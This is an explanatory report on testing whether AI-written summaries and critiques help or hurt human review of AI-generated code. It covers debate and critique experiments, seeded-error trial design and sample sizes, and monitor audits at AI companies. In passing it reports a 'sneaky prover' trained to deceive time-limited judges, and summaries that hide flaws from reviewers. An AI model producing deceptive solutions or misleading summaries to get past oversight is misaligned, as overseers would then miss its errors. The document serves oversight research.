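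As training went on, people working under a time limit became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The first result suggests that writing for a small model also makes solutions clearer to people. The second is worrying because the same process produces a model that is good at deceiving them. A developer would use only the helpful prover, but a reviewer can't easily confirm which kind of training a model has had.

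An agent with this training might put the length of a login session in one clearly named setting instead of spreading it across several files. But it might not mention the change in its description unless the verifier also penalised omissions.

### What these methods cost in time

The table gives reading times at 240 words a minute where the studies report only length.

| Experiment | What people did | Time |
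|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | Listed faults in a summary | About the same with and without critiques |
| McAleese and colleagues | Wrote a code review | About 50 minutes |
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | Answered with the story open | 57 seconds with arguments and quotations, 54 with quotations alone, 69 with neither |
| Michael and colleagues | Judged a debate or questioned an adviser | About 4 minutes of reading; debates were about a third shorter |
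| Khan and colleagues | Judged a debate | Up to 4 minutes of reading |
| Recchia and colleagues | Questioned an AI | About 7 minutes per question |
| Carro and colleagues | Judged a debate | Up to 2.5 minutes of reading |

Debate saved the most time in the experiment by Khan and colleagues. Reading one of the stories in full would take roughly 22 minutes, and people who can read them answer such questions correctly at least 89% of the time. Judges who read only the debate scored 88%. However, each debate settled one question with two possible answers that somebody had already written, whereas an engineer reviewing the login fix may not think to ask how long sessions last.

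The drawbacks of critiques come mainly from false alarms. In the earlier illustration, an engineer with 24 minutes caught 40% of the errors by reading a summary and reopening part of the source. Suppose a critic's comments raised the share of errors that leave a trace from 60% to 90%, and checking its false alarms took six minutes. She would then catch about 50%. But if the false alarms made her take the comments less seriously, so that she noticed 40% of the traces instead of half, her catch rate would fall to about 42%, and the lost attention would reduce it more than the lost six minutes did.

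### Who should write the summary

A separate model can describe a change without inheriting the agent's misunderstanding of the task, but it may overlook the same problems. Suppose the agent's description and the separate model's description each omit 40% of the important problems. If their omissions are independent, only 16% of the problems are missing from both. If the separate model also omits 80% of what the agent omitted, 32% are missing from both, and the second description adds little.

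Models from the same developer probably miss more of the same mistakes, because they share training data and sometimes much of their training. CriticGPT and the version of ChatGPT it was tested against started from the same partly trained model. CriticGPT still caught many bugs in ChatGPT's code, perhaps because finding a mistake is easier than avoiding it. But people had planted or already noticed most of those bugs, so the tests show less about mistakes that both models would miss.

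A model may also fail to mention a fault that it can detect. Saunders and colleagues found signs that their models were better at detecting flawed summaries than at explaining the flaws. Asking a model for a verdict as well as a list of faults might therefore reveal problems that the list omits.

Some evidence supports mixing models. When Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate, panels drawn from several models improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. Panels made up of copies of one model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which was not a significant change. The mixed panels also included stronger models and varied simulated personalities, so mixing models may not fully explain the improvement.

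For the login fix, the engineer could sensibly keep the agent's description as a statement of what the agent was trying to do. A model from another developer would then read the original request and the diff, but not the description, and list what changed and what looks wrong. Any disagreement between the two texts would show the engineer where to look. She would learn much less from agreement, and might easily read too much into it, as people did when two AI verdicts on a used car matched.

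## How can a team test whether summaries improve its reviews?

A team can plant known errors in a set of changes, have its reviewers judge some changes with a summary and some without, and compare the time they take and the errors they catch. The test has to include errors that the summary omits, because a summary is most likely to make reviewers miss those. The test also takes more reviews than most teams would expect.

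### Planting the errors

The team first has to choose a baseline that matches how it reviews now. If its reviewers read every line, they should also do so in the no-summary condition. If they usually decide within 15 minutes, every condition should have a 15-minute limit. Otherwise the trial compares the summary with a kind of review that the team doesn't do.

The best errors to plant are probably bugs that got past the team's own review and were found later. Two people should agree beforehand on how serious each one is, for example by estimating how many hours it would take to fix. They should also confirm that it really is an error. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of AI reviewers on hardware designs, most models appeared to miss 30% to 50% of one group of bugs until an audit found flaws in the automatic tests that decided which designs were faulty.

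After planting the errors, the team should run its usual summary tool on the changes and count how many of the errors the summaries mention, omit and misdescribe. It then edits the summaries to make three versions for each error. For the thirty-day sessions, one version would mention the change ("sessions now last thirty days"), another would omit it, and the third would misdescribe it ("session length is unchanged"). Different reviewers get different versions, so an error that is hard to spot doesn't count against only one type of summary.

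Reviewers can catch some errors only if they know what was requested. In *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026), an AI agent planted three omitted decisions, three defects visible in the document, and three conflicts with requirements that appeared only in an earlier conversation in each of 47 design documents. A reviewer who hasn't seen the conversation is unlikely to catch the conflicts, so a team that plants such conflicts should also show its reviewers the original request.

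Some changes should contain no planted errors, to show how often reviewers reject sound work. Such a comparison mattered in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), which tested an automated check on answers that an AI drew from databases. For several kinds of planted error, the check withheld 70% to 90% of the faulty answers, but it had already withheld a third to two-fifths of the answers before anyone planted errors in them.

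The team should use copies of the program, or block the merge automatically, so that a missed error can't reach customers.

### Assigning and recording the reviews

Each reviewer works in three conditions. In one, she sees only the source. In another, she reads the source and writes down a provisional verdict before opening the summary. In the third, she reads the summary first and can then open as much of the source as she likes. The team randomly divides its reviewers into three groups, does the same with the changes they review, and rotates the groups through the conditions.

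| | Changes 1–4 | Changes 5–8 | Changes 9–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers in group A | No summary | Source first | Summary first |
| Reviewers in group B | Source first | Summary first | No summary |
| Reviewers in group C | Summary first | No summary | Source first |

Every reviewer sees every condition, every change appears in every condition, and nobody sees the same change twice.

The rotation matters because if one condition happened to get the easy changes or the strong reviewers, that could easily outweigh any effect of the summary. In an experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent, whose code sometimes contained a defect that the visible checks did not catch. Participants found and fixed 8% of these defects in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest. Beginners found and fixed 17%,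 and advanced programmers 57%, though each of those groups had only six or seven people.

Participants also improved between rounds, resolving 28% of the hidden defects in the first and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done. A team should therefore shuffle the order of the changes for each reviewer and withhold the results until the end.

For each review, the team records the time to a decision, the planted errors found, any false alarms and the reviewer's confidence. Somebody who doesn't know which condition the reviewer was in should decide whether each comment identifies the planted error, and should check whether any apparent false alarm is a real, unplanted bug. The software can log how much of the source the reviewer opened. *First Come First Served* (2022), an experiment on file order in code review, recorded how long each file was visible on screen.

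Asking reviewers how thoroughly they checked, as well as how confident they are, may help. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a hidden defect. Their ratings of thoroughness were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. These ratings were useful mainly for comparing reviews by the same person, because some people give higher ratings than others.

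### How many reviews it takes

Suppose reviewers catch 60% of errors without a summary, and the team wants to know if the rate falls to 45% with one. It accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference by chance when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size (the test's *power*). If an *error-review* is one person's attempt at one planted error, the number needed in each condition is

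*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.60, *p*₂ is 0.45 and *p̄* is their average, 0.525. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% level and 80% power. The numerator is about 3.89 and the denominator is 0.0225, so *n* is 173, and detecting a smaller difference would take far more reviews.

| Catch rate falls from 60% to | Error-reviews needed in each condition |
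|---|---|
| 50% | 388 |
| 45% | 173 |
| 40% | 97 |
| 30% | 42 |

The final study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had only 24 wrong answers per display, so it could have detected only a very large difference.

The team also needs these numbers for each type of error separately. If every seeded change contains one error that the summary mentions, one that it omits and one that it misdescribes, getting 173 errors of each type takes 173 reviews per condition, or 519 across the three conditions. At 45 minutes each, those reviews would take 389 hours, plus the time spent on changes with no errors. A small team could drop the source-first condition and test only for a fall from 60% to 30% in the share of omitted errors that reviewers catch. That would take 84 reviews, or 63 hours. But the team would probably miss a fall of 10 or 15 points, so it could not conclude that the summary was safe if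 it found no difference.

The formula is valid only if error-reviews are independent, and they are not when the same people and changes recur. Comparing each reviewer with herself removes most of the effect of differences in skill, but a summary may still mislead some people more than others. A common adjustment multiplies the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of error-reviews each person contributes to a condition. The correlation *ρ* is 0 if a person's results are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. With 20 reviewers, *m* is about nine. If *ρ* is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.8, and the team needs about 311 error-reviews instead of 173.

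Reusing the same changes causes a similar problem. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) tested AI code reviewers on planted defects. It at first treated 24 runs as independent and found a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.019), but the difference was no longer significant after a correction for related runs.

### From results to a decision

The numbers in this table are invented, and assume 173 reviews in each condition.

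| | No summary | Source first | Summary first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per review | 44 | 47 | 27 |
| Confidence (0 to 100) | 66 | 71 | 80 |
| Share of changed lines opened | 96% | 95% | 41% |
| False alarms per review | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Catch rate, errors the summary mentions | 60% | 68% | 63% |
| Catch rate, errors it misdescribes | 61% | 64% | 60% |
| Catch rate, errors it omits | 59% | 58% | 38% |

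Reading the summary first saves 17 minutes and makes reviewers more confident, but they catch far fewer of the errors it omits. The 95% confidence interval for that fall is about 11 to 31 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The results for the other errors are less certain. For errors the summary misdescribes, the interval runs from a fall of 11 points to a rise of 9, so the team can't rule out some harm there too.

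The average of the three catch rates depends on the mix of errors the team chose to plant. Here it falls from 60% to about 54%, which a team might accept to save 17 minutes. But if the team's tool omits 70% of the errors that matter, mentions 15% and misdescribes 15%, the catch rate falls from about 59% to 45%.

By Lijo's break-even rule, whether to read the summary first depends on how long it takes to fix an error that the review misses. If one change in ten contains an error that the summary omits, reading the summary first saves 1,700 minutes over a hundred reviews but lets through about two more errors. It is then worthwhile only if such an error takes less than about 13 hours to fix.

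Given these results, the team could reasonably allow summary-first review for small changes to the website's appearance, and require reviewers to read the source first for anything that affects logins or payments. It could also have ordinary software, rather than the summarising model, list every changed setting and permission beside the summary. A second trial could be much smaller, because it would only need to compare how often reviewers catch errors the summary leaves out, with and without the list.

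### Guidance and published results

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department, already recommends part of this. It advises organisations to limit each reviewer's workload and to check for overload by tracking the time spent on each item (*dwell time*), the share of AI decisions that reviewers override, the share of seeded errors they detect, how long items have been waiting for approval, and the number of approvals per hour. If the load is too high, it recommends slowing the system down, pausing less important agents or adding reviewers.

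Reid and colleagues also recommend slipping known bad outputs and replays of past near misses into the items awaiting approval. For past cases, someone first works out the right answer with plenty of time, and the organisation then compares that answer with what reviewers catch under a normal workload. In another of their tests, reviewers reconstruct what happened in a finished piece of work and where they could have intervened.

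The same framework recommends giving reviewers tools that summarise agents' traces. An organisation that follows this advice would still need to compare reviews with and without the summaries, because it can't tell from a detection rate alone whether they help.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes comparing the override rate with the AI's measured error rate. If an agent is wrong 5% of the time and a reviewer has never overridden it, she is not really reviewing. The paper also proposes measuring how many seeded faults reviewers catch without AI help, and how often they record their own judgement before seeing the AI's.

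*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have planted failures to test the AI systems that monitor agents at Anthropic and OpenAI, but that nobody has run, or at least published, a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors flag. At Anthropic, software filters and summarises roughly 100,000 flagged transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. The company acknowledges that it has not extensively evaluated the summarising or the human review. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws across all agent activity and measuring how many get past both the monitors and the people. This would also expose flaws that a summary had hidden.

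One published trial, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), compared people checking debt cases with and without an AI assistant that cited its evidence. (A default judgment is a court's ruling against somebody who never responded to a lawsuit.) Average accuracy was 5.3 percentage points higher with the assistant. The results also cover each legal requirement separately, as a team's own results should. People with the assistant made 62% fewer errors about one of the balances they had to check, while the time saved was not statistically significant for two of the requirements.

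Airport security has used seeded errors for much longer. According to a 2016 report by the US Government Accountability Office, software adds fictional guns and explosives to X-ray images of real passengers' bags, and screeners who spot too few of them in a month have to retrain. The Transportation Security Administration keeps its target score secret. It may replace images that nearly everyone spots, and it reassesses those that people often miss in case they are unrealistically hard. However, nearly 14% of airports submitted no results in 2013.

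### Why test scores can be too high

People look harder when they expect a test. According to a 2019 GAO report, a contractor repeated the undercover tests that TSA staff had been running at their own airports, and screeners did worse. The TSA attributed the earlier, better results partly to the difficulty of keeping local tests secret. It now tells airports to vary the timing and use testers the screeners won't recognise, and a separate team repeats some of the tests. A software team could ask somebody from another team to plant the errors and submit the changes at unpredictable times.

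Seeing one error may also help people find the next. Participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task contained an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that alertness fades quickly. A trial with errors in most changes could therefore give a much higher catch rate than ordinary work, where errors are rarer. Similarly, the AI reviewer that Lijo tested looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews when he told it that errors were rare.

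Extra alertness during a trial may not raise the catch rate equally in every condition. A reviewer who suspects that the summary has left something out will open more of the source than she normally would, which would make summaries look safer than they are.

Planted errors can also be easier to find than real ones. In *RTLReviewBench*, AI reviewers missed 9 of 504 planted bugs and 28 of 504 real bugs in the same designs. This may be because a planted bug often changes a single visible symbol, while a real one sits in code that looks right throughout. The automated check in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model itself had produced, a far lower share than for planted errors. Neither study tested human reviewers, but the same explanation could apply to them.

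The team should therefore keep a record of real errors as well. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes logging, for each piece of AI-generated work, what kind of human review it received, how much AI assisted that review, and which defects were found later, including their severity and how long they took to find. If reviewers who read summaries do well in the trial but the team keeps logging defects that those summaries omitted, the planted errors were probably too easy to find.
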